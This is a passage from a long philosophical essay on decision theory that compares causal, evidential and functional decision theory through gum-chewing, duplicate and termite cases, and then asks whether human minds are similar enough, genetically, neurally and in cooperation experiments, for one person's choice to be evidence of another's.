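The usual objection to acting on correlations is a case in which an act is evidence of a harmful gene. Oesterheld quotes a version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a medical study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10 per cent of people who don't. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and it reports these death rates.

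| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
| **Doesn't chew gum** | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers the risk by 10 percentage points for people with the gene and by 3 for people without it. Chewers die more often because the gene makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. (The two studies don't quite fit together, since no mixture of 89 and 8 per cent gives 90 per cent, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

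Suppose that 95 per cent of chewers have the gene and 5 per cent of non-chewers do. Someone who knows nothing else about herself should think she has an 85 per cent chance of dying young if she chews and a 15 per cent chance if she doesn't. According to a simple evidential calculation, she should therefore refuse the gum. But whether or not she has the gene, refusing makes her more likely to die young.

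Most people think she should chew. Causal decision theorists add that Ruth's choice has the same structure. Chewing is better whether or not the gene is present, just as defecting is better whichever button the duplicate presses. Refusing gum is a good sign about one's genes, and cooperating is a good sign about what the duplicate does, but neither act changes what it is a sign of. They argue that if it is foolish to refuse gum for the sake of the good sign, it is foolish to cooperate for the same reason.

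One reply, known as the "tickle defence", is that evidential decision theory, properly applied, also recommends chewing. Ellery Eells defended a version of it in the 1980s, and Ahmed examines it in a chapter on realistic cases in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The gene presumably leads people to chew by giving them a noticeable craving, or "tickle". Once someone knows whether she has the craving, her decision is no further evidence about her genes, because the craving screens it off. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no longer evidence of rain once you know that a sprinkler has been running.

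Suppose that 90 per cent of people with the craving have the gene and 10 per cent of people without the craving do. The chance of dying young is then as follows.

| | If she chews | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **She has the craving** | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| **She doesn't have the craving** | 16.1% | 19.8% |

The craving is terrible news, but chewing is better in each row, so the evidential formula now recommends it. The defence assumes that the gene works through something she can notice. If it subtly biased how she weighs evidence, she might find no craving and still have reason to treat her decision as a symptom of the gene. Oesterheld adds that the people in the first study presumably didn't know gum protects against abscesses. Their choices are therefore a poor guide to what the gene would lead someone to do after reading both studies and calculating the risks.

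### Does knowing your own motives break the link?

The tickle defence may apply too broadly. If noticing a craving stops a choice from being evidence about a gene, noticing a motive might stop it from being evidence about another person. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that Eells's defence leads to a version of evidential decision theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidential decision theorist who wants to chew gum and also cooperate with similar people needs to explain why self-knowledge stops a choice from being evidence about the gene but not about the other person.

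Whether a correlation without causation gives two people a reason to act depends on what they share. Suppose two sisters play Lewis's game, in which each can take or leave $1,000 and receives $1 million only if the other leaves hers. They share a temperament, which is equally likely to be competitive or trusting. Competitive people leave the $1,000 20 per cent of the time and trusting people 80 per cent of the time, and given their temperament the sisters choose independently. If a sister doesn't know which temperament they have, she should think the other is 68 per cent likely to leave the $1,000 if she does and 32 per cent likely if she doesn't. Under evidential decision theory, leaving it is therefore worth $359,000 more than taking it.

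Now suppose she realises that she is competitive. The chance that her sister leaves the thousand is then 20 per cent whatever she does, so Δ falls from .36 to zero and taking the thousand is worth $1,000 more than leaving it. Knowing her own temperament has removed the correlation, as noticing the craving did in the gum case.

Ruth's choice stays correlated with her duplicate's even if she has this kind of self-knowledge. Like the prisoners in Ahmed's suggestion, she and her duplicate share a way of deliberating as well as their motives, and she learns the result of her deliberation only by deciding. Two ordinary people probably share some motives and, to some extent, a way of deliberating. Once each knows her own motives and how often people with those motives cooperate, only a shared way of deliberating can keep their choices correlated.

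A person may also know what she is going to decide, and this can break even the link between copies. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent's brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, she must think that only a cosmic ray would make her take the $100. Taking the $100 would then mean a net loss of $900, so the evidential formula recommends taking the $1.

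Suppose Ruth is similarly confident that she will cooperate, and thinks that only a muscle spasm could make her press the other button. Like Hofstadter's schoolgirl, she has no reason to expect the same slip from anyone else, so the evidential formula now favours defecting. The same is true if she is confident that she will defect and thinks that only a spasm could make her cooperate. She has an evidential reason to cooperate only if she thinks that a different choice would result from different reasoning.

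Self-knowledge doesn't always protect an evidential decision theorist from a bad recommendation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly reliable predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if asked to by letter. He sends the letter if there are no termites and she would pay, or if there are termites and she would refuse. The letter explains all this. Once she receives it, paying is proof that she has no termites, even if she knows all her own motives, so the evidential formula recommends paying.

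But paying doesn't get rid of termites. Suppose one house in a hundred has them. People who would pay get the letter whenever their house has no termites, so they lose an average of $990 more than people who would refuse. The taunt about riches therefore applies here to the evidential decision theorist, who would pay.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends cooperating with a copy, chewing the gum and refusing to pay. In functional decision theory, a person chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. Ruth reasons that if her procedure output "cooperate", it would do so in both rooms, and she would get $3. If it output "defect", she would get $1. She therefore cooperates.

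Formally, the theory resembles causal decision theory. In one version of the causal theory, the value of an act is

E(V | do(my act = a))

where E is an expected value, V is how good the outcome is, and "do" means setting something by hand and changing only what depends on it. In functional decision theory, the value is

E(V | do(the output of my procedure = a))

The duplicate's button doesn't depend on Ruth's act, but both buttons depend on the output of the procedure. The gene depends on neither her act nor that output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents functional decision theory as a correction to both of its rivals, since evidential decision theory treats spurious correlations as relevant and causal decision theory treats some relevant ones as spurious.

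| | Exact copy | Gum, craving unknown | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Defect | Chew | Refuse |
| **Evidential** | Cooperate | Don't chew | Pay |
| **Functional** | Cooperate | Chew | Refuse |

Like Hofstadter, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this kind of dependence to arithmetic. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will show the same sum for 6288 and 1048, even if they have different designs. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and choosing a green one instead would not have changed the other's colour. Functional decision theorists treat a copy's choice like the sum, while they treat the gum-chewer's gene more like the colour.

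A procedure has only one output for a given input, so when Ruth supposes a different output, she is supposing something impossible. It is like asking what would follow if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. Schwarz objects that in mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so the supposition would imply both that the duplicate cooperates and that it defects. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning and call this gap the theory's main drawback. They consider the problem technical, because mathematicians already reason sensibly about statements that may turn out to be impossible.

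### What counts as the same procedure?

Exact copies run the same procedure, however we define "procedure". The theory's recommendation is less clear when Ruth faces a near-copy, such as a duplicate who has lost one childhood memory but is almost certain to choose as she does, because it depends on what her procedure includes. If it includes everything in her brain, the near-copy runs a different procedure, and its choice doesn't depend on the output of hers. Ruth should then defect, as she would under causal decision theory. If her procedure includes only the steps that lead to this decision, and the lost memory plays no part in them, the two share a procedure and Ruth should cooperate.

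Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a predictor's model of someone is imperfect, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". This suggests that small differences should matter only a little. One way to get this result is to let Ruth be unsure whether the near-copy shares her procedure. Suppose she thinks it does with probability s, and that otherwise it has an even chance of cooperating, whatever she does. Cooperating is then better when

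2s > 1.5 × (1 − s)

which means that s must be greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Losing one memory might lower s from 1 to .99, and she would still cooperate.

This calculation removes the sudden jump only if there is a fact about whether the two share a procedure, since otherwise Ruth has nothing to be unsure about. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no such fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and no sign wherever the first shows a minus. The two are doing the same calculation if people in the foreign country use that symbol to mean "plus", but different ones if they use it to mean "minus". The interpretation changes nothing physical about either machine, so MacAskill thinks it is arbitrary which calculation we say the second one performs.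 With brains, whether Ruth should cooperate could depend on which interpretation we choose.

MacAskill also objects that most correlations between people don't come from shared procedures. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and a predictor fills the boxes by nationality. The predictor does better than chance without running or modelling anyone's reasoning. Functional decision theory would apparently treat this as a mere statistical link and recommend taking both boxes, even though the chooser has the same evidence about the money as she would if an equally accurate predictor had modelled her. He adds that if we gradually made a simple physical cause more like a predictor, a tiny change would at some point reverse the theory's advice.

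This objection matters a great deal for ordinary people, because two people may make the same choice due to similar schooling or habits without working through the problem in the same way. An evidential decision theorist takes into account whatever correlation remains given what she knows. A functional decision theorist must first work out how much of that correlation comes from shared reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding such dependencies in real data is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

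Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives a numerical example of imperfect similarity. Two players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Topper supposes that the two decisions are "80% correlated", meaning that the other player makes the same choice with probability 0.8. The expected payoff is then 5.8 for cooperating and 5.2 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the probability of a match is above 0.75.

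The arithmetic is the same as an evidential decision theorist's. Topper adds that the correlation must be real, but the 80 per cent figure doesn't show whether it comes from a shared procedure or a shared upbringing. He assumes the right kind of link, and he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody has a method for detecting one from raw data. His example therefore shows what a functional decision theorist should do once she knows how strong the dependence is, but this is hard to know with near-copies.

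### Is the advice acceptable even for exact copies?

Some critics reject functional decision theory even where its recommendation is clear. MacAskill describes a choice between two boxes. The left box is free, and the right box costs $100. Long ago, a predictor ran a simulation of the chooser and put a bomb in the left box if the simulation chose the right box. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation chose the right box, so there is a bomb in the left one. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. Functional decision theory still recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because if the chooser's decision procedure had the output "left", the simulation would have chosen the left box and there would be no bomb. Causal and evidential decision theorists both say the chooser should pay the $100.

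The chooser in the bomb case is like someone who already knows what her copy did. Most evidential arguments for cooperating with a copy no longer apply once she knows this, because her choice gives her no new evidence about the copy's. Someone can therefore find it absurd to take the bomb and still cooperate, on evidential grounds, with a copy whose choice they don't know.

Schwarz rejects the recommendation for the unseen duplicate too. In his version, a prisoner and her clone get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. He thinks the prisoner should confess, and calls the opposite advice "insane". He also doubts that people who follow functional decision theory do better in general. In one example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same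 choice and followed functional decision theory. Under that theory, the man should have children, because if it ruled them out, he would probably never have been born. He will have a worse life than a causal decision theorist in his position.

Schwarz proposes caring about each other as a simpler way to get people to cooperate. If Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, staying silent is never worse for her than confessing, and it is better if the clone stays silent. In Ruth's game, caring equally about her duplicate would make cooperating better whatever the duplicate does. A causal decision theorist can recommend cooperating to people who care in this way without mentioning correlation. The proposal may explain why cooperation evolved, but it doesn't tell Ruth what to do, because she cares only about her own money.

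Schwarz concedes that, in a similar disagreement over blackmail, neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement right from neutral premises. A later essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as deadlocked. It treats functional decision theory, which has many supporters on the online forum LessWrong, as a theory about commitment, a subject on which the two sides disagree less.

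### Committing before the copying

A causal decision theorist who defects against a copy of herself would have committed to cooperating if she had had the chance before the copy was made. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program that can rewrite itself both before and after someone copies it, and then plays a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, a rewrite will affect both programs, so causal decision theory recommends changing into a program that cooperates. After the copying, a rewrite affects only one of them, so the same theory recommends making no change and defecting.

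In Oesterheld's human version of his 20-player game, someone learns that tomorrow she will play against 19 copies of herself, who will be made overnight, for a thousand times the usual stakes. She has a book on committing oneself by self-hypnosis. She will get $38,000 if she reads it and commits to cooperating, but only $5,000 if she does nothing, because she and all her copies will then defect. A causal decision theorist should therefore read the book.

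The copy case and the gum case also differ in what a commitment would cause. A causal decision theorist would bind herself to cooperate before being copied, since this changes what her copy will do, but she would not bind herself to refuse gum, since that wouldn't change her genes. She can therefore agree that the cases differ in an important way and still deny that this gives her a reason to cooperate once the copy exists.

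Yudkowsky and Soares think it counts against a theory if its followers would pay to stop following it. Some causal decision theorists accept this consequence. They hold that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally later, just as it can be rational to lock away one's car keys before a party. They think the commitment is worth making because of its effects, which it can no longer have once the chance to make it has passed.

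Their concession doesn't apply to two people who merely happen to be alike. The two were alike before either thought about prisoner's dilemmas, and neither was copied from the other. As Oesterheld notes, an agent has a causal reason to commit only when the copies or predictions will be made from a future version of that agent.

### Why an experiment would not settle it

Suppose we could duplicate a thousand people and have each play Ruth's game against their own copy. Players in pairs that cooperated would get $3 each, and players in pairs that defected would get $1 each. Both sides predict this, but they disagree about what a cooperator would have got by defecting. A causal decision theorist says $5, because she holds the copy's choice fixed. Leslie would say $1, because the copy would have defected too. The experiment couldn't show which of them is right, because each player makes only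 one of the two choices.

Forcing a player's finger onto the other button wouldn't show whether the correlation gives her a reason to act. If her copy was going to cooperate, it still would, and she would get $5. That would only confirm that the buttons have no causal connection, which nobody doubts. An evidential decision theorist would say that a forced movement isn't a decision and so is no evidence of what the copy will decide.

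Topper hopes simulated evolution can help resolve the dispute. In his design, a population of 10,000 programs plays games in random pairs, and the more successful programs leave more descendants. Before a prisoner's dilemma, each program receives a signal that identifies the other's type correctly 90 per cent of the time. The simulation can show which types spread under those conditions. But because of the signal, a program's type affects how others treat it, so a causal decision theorist has an ordinary reason to want to be a type that others cooperate with. She can accept any result and still say that a program should defect once it has sent its signal, if it cares only about its own payoff in that round.

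## Are human minds a tight cluster among all possible minds?

Ruth's duplicate is imaginary, and the people she deals with have had different lives from hers. To apply the evidential argument to them, she needs a reason to think they decide as she does. One possible reason is that all humans are extremely alike compared with the other minds that could exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), though he doesn't use it to argue for cooperation.

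Bostrom writes that human minds must form "a small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. His example is Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the British television comedian. He thinks the two are very similar compared with the full range of logically possible minds, and that their personalities seem vastly different to us because we judge by the range of people we know.

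Bostrom supports this by comparing their brains. Anyone who saw the two brains side by side would recognise them as the same kind of thing, and might not be able to tell whose was whose. A microscope would show the same layered cortex, the same types of neuron and the same neurotransmitters. He adds in a footnote that differences that look small can be "functionally profound".

Bostrom warns against expecting human motives in machines. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would find the women attractive. An evolved alien might at least care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

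Bostrom's warning requires only that human minds occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, so that knowing people is a poor guide to the rest. He draws no conclusion about whether two people would make the same choice. His warning would be just as sound if people split evenly in every prisoner's dilemma.

### The argument from sexual reproduction

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 description of a similar map. A tiny circle contains all humans, and a larger but still tiny circle contains all biological life. The rest of the huge map is other possible minds. The map lies within a still larger space of "optimization processes", which includes natural selection because it produces complex machinery without being a mind.

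Yudkowsky gave a biological reason to think human minds are tightly clustered in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, also from 2008. A complex organ or mental ability depends on many genes working together. Suppose one requires six genes, each carried independently by a tenth of the population. Only one person in a million would have all six. The genes would do almost nothing for everyone else, so natural selection would barely favour them.

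Complex adaptations must therefore evolve one gene at a time. A gene that is useful by itself spreads to nearly everyone, and then a second gene that depends on the first can spread. This process repeats, and by the time an adaptation involves dozens of genes, the whole species has it. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein's brain had nearly the same design as a village idiot's, and that human beings must be "very nearly clones".

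The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides had already made this argument in more detail in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They compare an organism to a car engine. The colour of the radiator hose can vary freely, but a radical change to one part will stop the engine unless other parts change to match. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, so if two parents had organs built to different plans, their children would get parts that didn't fit together. Human stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity but share the same basic design, and Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of the mind's mechanisms.

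They explain the large amount of genetic variation between people as a defence against parasites. Three houses could have the same floor plan even if one were built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Their residents would find the layouts identical, but termites that ate the wooden house could not eat the other two. Similarly, people can have different proteins, which makes it harder for a parasite to move from one person to the next, while their organs all work in the same way.

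Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised two objections. The first is that a gene can spread before the gene it depends on is nearly universal. If a fifth of the population has the first gene, the second gets a fifth of its full advantage, which may be enough for it to spread as long as it does no harm on its own. The second objection is that natural selection can keep both forms of a trait in a population indefinitely if the trait is more useful when it is rare.

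Tooby and Cosmides accept that this second process occurs, and one of their examples is a population with both cooperators and defectors in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They doubt that the two types would have different sets of genes, since reproduction would break up the sets. They think it more likely that everyone has the machinery for both strategies, and that a single gene, a cue from the environment or a judgement about the situation selects one of them. People would then share the common human design without necessarily choosing alike. Ruth and a stranger could have the same machinery, with hers set to cooperate and his set to defect.

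### From closeness to linked choices

Anyone who wants to use Bostrom's claim as a reason to cooperate has to add two steps of their own. The full argument would be:

1. Any two human minds are close together in the space of possible minds.
2. Minds that are close together make decisions in similar ways.
3. If two people make decisions in similar ways, each one's choice is evidence that the other will choose the same.

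The first step requires measuring the distance between minds, and there is no agreed way to do that. Yampolskiy treats minds as computer programs, which suggests counting the places where two programs differ, but that count can be a poor guide to whether they make the same choices. Suppose a program works through Ruth's game in a million lines of code and presses a button at the end. Swapping the two buttons in the last line changes only that line, but the new program will always make the opposite choice. Two programs can also share no code and always agree, like Yudkowsky and Soares's calculators with different designs.

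Yampolskiy also describes a proposal by Ivan Havel, who gives each ability its own axis and each mind a position along it. The distance between two minds then depends on which abilities we include and how much weight we give them. The computer scientist and philosopher Aaron Sloman, who wrote about the structure of the space of possible minds in 1984, thought it contained many discontinuities. If so, a small change in a mind's design could make a large difference to what it does.

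We could instead call two minds close if they respond the same way to the same situations. Yampolskiy suggests something similar as a test of whether two minds understand each other. This measure would bear directly on Ruth's question, but she could not use it to predict people's choices from their brains, because she would have to know how often people choose alike before she could call them close.

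Calling the cluster "tight" also means little without a standard of comparison. Yampolskiy calls the differences between human minds trivial in the context of "the full infinite spectrum of possible mind designs". He shows that the spectrum is infinite by imagining a mind with a favourite number, then a copy whose favourite number is one higher, and so on. But any finite group is a negligible part of an infinite set, however varied its members are.

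The Arbital reference article *Mind design space is wide* supposes that designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices. If we settled a billion such choices by coin toss, two random minds would differ in about 500 million of them, and almost every pair would be within 50,000 of that figure. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) explains that, more generally, as a space gains dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours become almost equally distant from it, and distance stops being a useful guide to similarity.

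People inherit their design from common ancestors, so they are not random points, and the distances between them could still be informative. But it is very easy to be closer than a random pair. Two people who differed in 4 million of the billion choices would be 125 times closer than two random minds, yet any one of those differences might be enough to make one of them cooperate and the other defect.

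### Genes and brain cells

How genetically similar two people are depends on which differences are counted. Any two people's DNA is often said to be 99.9 per cent identical, and Tooby and Cosmides put the figure above 99.99 per cent. The US National Human Genome Research Institute now gives 99.6 per cent. Its *Human Genomic Variation* (2023) explains that the 99.9 per cent figure covers only single-letter differences and omits longer stretches of DNA that some people have and others lack. Of the 6 billion letters in a typical person's genome, about 27 million differ from a reference sequence, and more than 20 million of these are in some 25,000 large "structural variants".

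Estimates of how many structural variants people have, relative to a reference genome, have risen as the technology has improved. *Structural variation in 1,019 diverse humans based on long-read sequencing* (Schloissnig, Pani and colleagues, 2025) covers people from 26 populations and uses a method that reads long stretches of DNA at once. It reports a median of about 24,000 structural variants per person in those of African ancestry and 19,300 in everyone else. An older method had found fewer than 10,000 per person in the same samples.

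None of these figures measures how alike people's minds are. NHGRI notes that most variants don't affect how a genome functions, but a small subset do, and a few directly cause diseases. Counting the letters that differ therefore overstates how many differences matter, but a high percentage of matching letters doesn't show that the differences are unimportant.

Tooby and Cosmides report that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7 per cent between races. If shared biology makes one person's choice evidence of another's, Ruth has little biological reason to expect a stronger link with her neighbour than with someone on another continent. Any stronger link would have to come from something else they share, such as culture.

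The evidence that human brains share a common plan is strong at the level of cells. *Interindividual variation in human cortical cell type abundance and expression* (2023) examined tissue from 75 adults who had surgery for epilepsy or tumours. Nearly all the cell nuclei belonged to one of 125 types, although people differed in how common each type was and in how active its genes were.

*Inter-individual variation of cellular and gene-expression properties of the human striatum* (Burger, Yoo et al., 2026) analysed 3.9 million nuclei from 178 brain donors. Most came from the striatum, a region that contributes to motivation and decision making. Every donor had the expected types of cell, but in different proportions. The researchers estimate that in at least half of all pairs of people, one person's share of astrocytes (cells that support neurons) is at least 1.2 times the other's. For microglia,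 the brain's immune cells, the factor is 1.4. Donors with an unusually large share of either type in one region tended to have an unusually large share of it in other regions too, which suggests that the differences weren't just accidents of sampling. These findings fit Tooby and Cosmides's prediction that people have the same parts in different amounts.

But the microscopic similarities Bostrom describes extend to other primates. Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, compared more than 570,000 cell nuclei from a part of the cortex that humans use for language. They found 57 corresponding cell types in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas also had very similar proportions of these cells, in similar layers. Only a few hundred genes showed a distinctively human pattern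 of activity, and many of these genes are involved in connections between neurons.

At this level of detail, Arendt's cortex would look much like both Hill's and a gorilla's. But we would not conclude that a gorilla would reason about Ruth's game as Arendt would. This supports Bostrom's footnote, since brains built from the same types of cell can have very different abilities.

### Telling one brain from another

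Bostrom's remark that we might not know whose brain was whose is true of a casual observer, but researchers with scanners can do much better. They often use "functional connectivity", a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. To identify someone, they match a new scan to the most similar one among earlier scans of many people. *Spine-prints* (2026) describes a study that identified up to 95 per cent of 126 people in this way. The most distinctive connections were in the frontoparietal network, which helps to control attention and planning.

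Later studies found that the method works with fewer connections and across adulthood. *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome* (Byrge and Kennedy, 2019) used about 3,300 scans and found that as few as 40 of 64,620 connections could identify a person. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* (2023) reported successful identification among 483 adults aged 18 to 89.

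The brain's anatomy can be even more distinctive than its connectivity. *Brain functional connectivity and anatomical features as predictors of cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) tested both as ways to identify 66 young people. Connectivity identified 80 to 85 per cent of them, and most of the anatomical measures identified nearly all. *Identification of individual subjects based on neuroanatomical measures obtained 7 years earlier* (2022) showed that people remain recognisable from their brain anatomy after seven years.

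A researcher with earlier scans of Arendt and Hill could therefore probably tell their brains apart, but this doesn't show that the brains are very different. Police can identify people by their fingerprints even though everyone's fingertips have the same basic design. In principle, 33 yes-or-no features are enough to give each of 8 billion people a unique combination. Identification requires only that the differences between people are stable and larger than the errors in measuring them.

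The similarity between two people's scans is more informative. *The Healthy Brain Network Serial Scanning Initiative* (2017) compared whole patterns of connectivity. Scans of the same person from different sessions had an average correlation of .599, where 1 is a perfect correlation, while scans of different people averaged .445. By this measure, scans of two different people are about three quarters as similar as two scans of the same person. Much of the pattern is common to everyone, and a smaller but recognisable part is individual.

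Even a precise measure of how similar two people's brains are might do little to predict whether they will behave alike. *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes* (2024) found that brain scans from the UK Biobank health study were only weakly connected to behaviour, and that simpler information about people predicted it better. The second step of the argument, from closeness to similar ways of deciding, therefore needs evidence about decisions as well as brains.

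### When a tight cluster links choices

People can follow the same decision procedure and still choose differently. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that everyone has the same mechanism for regulating aggression, but that inherited differences in its threshold give some people a "shorter fuse". Similarly, everyone might cooperate in a certain game if their score for concern about others is above 50, but have different scores.

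If scores are spread evenly between 49 and 51, people form a very tight cluster, but half of them cooperate and half defect. As in Neal's model, Δ is zero for anyone who knows this. Widening or narrowing the cluster around the threshold makes no difference.

Now suppose Ruth knows how widely scores are spread but not where the cluster lies. She thinks the average is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and she will find out her own score only by deciding. The cluster is then very likely to be entirely on one side of the threshold, so if she cooperates, she should expect nearly everyone else to cooperate too. The formula that gives Δ from a player's uncertainty about the cooperation rate yields these values.

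| Distance from lowest to highest score | Δ if the average could be anything from 0 to 100 | Δ if Ruth knows the average is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | .99 | 0 |
| 40 points | .73 | 0 |

A tight cluster makes one person's choice strong evidence of another's only if the chooser doesn't know which side of the threshold between two choices the cluster is on. Bostrom's claim concerns how close human minds are compared with other possible minds, and it does not establish where the thresholds for particular choices lie. Many lie well away from the cluster, as when almost everyone pulls their hand out of a fire. But Hofstadter's friends, whose minds were very similar by Bostrom's standard, split 14 to 6 over a prisoner's dilemma.

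If Ruth faces a problem so unfamiliar that she has no idea how anyone would respond, the common human design is a reason to start by expecting a stranger to respond as she does. Once she has seen people choose, it is no longer a reason to expect this. In the example with scores, if she saw one person cooperate and another defect, she would know that the threshold falls inside the cluster. Δ would then drop to .20, however narrow the cluster was, which is below the minimum of .43 she would need to cooperate in her original game.

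## How often do similar people make the same choice?

Six of Hofstadter's 20 friends cooperated and fourteen defected. If we draw two of them at random, the chance that they made the same choice is

(6 × 5 + 14 × 13) / (20 × 19) = 212/380

or about 56 per cent. That is a little better than a coin toss, and it could pass for a weak link between the friends' choices. But suppose one of the players knows in advance that the group will split 6 to 14, though not who will do what. If she cooperates, five of the other 19 are cooperators, so the chance that any one of them cooperates is 5/19, or 26 per cent. If she defects, all six cooperators are among the others, and the chance is 6/19, or 32 per cent. Δ is −1/19, so her cooperating is very slight evidence that another player defects.

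Δ is negative because her own choice counts towards the known total. In a population of a million with a known rate of cooperation, Δ is practically zero. Suppose instead that she has watched the 20 play and is a twenty-first player from the same large population. Her own choice is then slight evidence about what everyone who has not yet played will do. With a uniform prior, Δ is 1/(n + 3), which here is 1/23, or about .04.

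To measure Δ, a researcher has to compare how often cooperators' partners cooperate with how often defectors' partners do, because the match rate alone does not determine any of these values. When the two members of a pair are interchangeable, the difference between those two rates equals the ordinary correlation between the members' choices, scored 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. This is the right Δ for a player who knows the general rate of cooperation and regards her own pair as typical.

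### Strangers

Most of the evidence about strangers comes from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a pot, which the experimenter increases and shares among them. According to Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*, a research team combined 511 American experiments, most of them with students, and found that cooperation rose from 38 to 46 per cent between 1956 and 2017. If 42 per cent of players cooperate, the midpoint of that range, two drawn at random would make the same choice 51 per cent of the time.

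The *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, which cover 63,342 participants, show how much the cooperation rate depends on the experiment. Letting players talk would raise a rate of 42 per cent to an estimated 55 or so. Playing repeatedly instead of once would lower it from 42 to about 39, though that difference could be due to chance. Rates still vary a good deal after adjusting for such features. If the typical rate is 42 per cent, about two thirds of the groups would have underlying rates between 28 and 57 per cent.

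Because of this remaining variation, a player's choice is some evidence of what the others will choose if she knows the average cooperation rate but not the rate in her own experiment. The formula for an uncertain cooperation rate gives her a Δ of about .08. That is far more than Lewis's game requires, but less than the .13 needed in Oesterheld's 20-player game and much less than Ruth needs. Some of the variation must come from details of the game that a player can see, so .08 is probably too high.

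How often people cooperate depends partly on the payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, with more than 3,500 participants in total. She separated the risk of cooperating alone from the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Risk best explained why cooperation varied between one-shot games, while temptation best explained why it varied between games with a fixed number of rounds. A player who was certain that her partner would match her would ignore both, because each matters only if the two players choose differently. Mengel's result suggests that many people take that possibility seriously, but it doesn't show whether their choices are linked.

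### Differences between countries

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, put the same decision to 50,339 people in 125 countries. They matched each participant with a stranger from the same country and offered a choice between $100 and $70, adjusted for local prices. If both people chose the smaller amount, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. In most countries, participants knew that a lottery might select their decision to be carried out.

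*Homo cooperans* (2026), which covers 101,123 people in 125 countries, found that 69 per cent of people worldwide cooperated by taking the smaller amount. The rate was above half in 121 of the countries, and ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to about 92 per cent in the highest-scoring country.

These rates don't carry over to Ruth's game, because the donation changes the incentives. A participant who cares only about her own money should take the $100. But if she values the donation at more than $30, she does better by cooperating when the other person cooperates, because her choice then helps to cause the donation. If she expects 69 per cent of people to cooperate, she should cooperate even under causal decision theory once the donation is worth more than about $43 to her. A high rate of cooperation in this experiment therefore doesn't indicate that people treat their own choices as evidence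 of what strangers will choose.

Earlier experiments also found differences between societies. Andre and colleagues describe public goods games that Joseph Henrich's team ran in seven small-scale societies. The team reported in 2001 that cooperation varied with how much people took part in markets and how much cooperation mattered in local life. Later researchers found that cooperation also varied among students in 15 countries, and among about 18,000 people in 42 countries who played a prisoner's dilemma online.

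But Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies and found that cooperation varied very little between them. Grouping the societies by culture explained none of the variation. Andre and colleagues attribute the conflicting results mainly to method. The older experiments differed in group size, payment, communication and much else, which Spadaro's team had to adjust for statistically, and 85 per cent of the studies used samples, such as students, that did not represent the population.

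Giving everyone the same decision is the better way to compare countries, but one decision may be a poor measure of cooperation in general. Across the 42 countries with both measures, the cooperation rate in the climate experiment explains only about 9 per cent of the variation in cooperation in the online prisoner's dilemma. Some of the difference between Egypt and Sweden could reflect attitudes to global warming or to charities.

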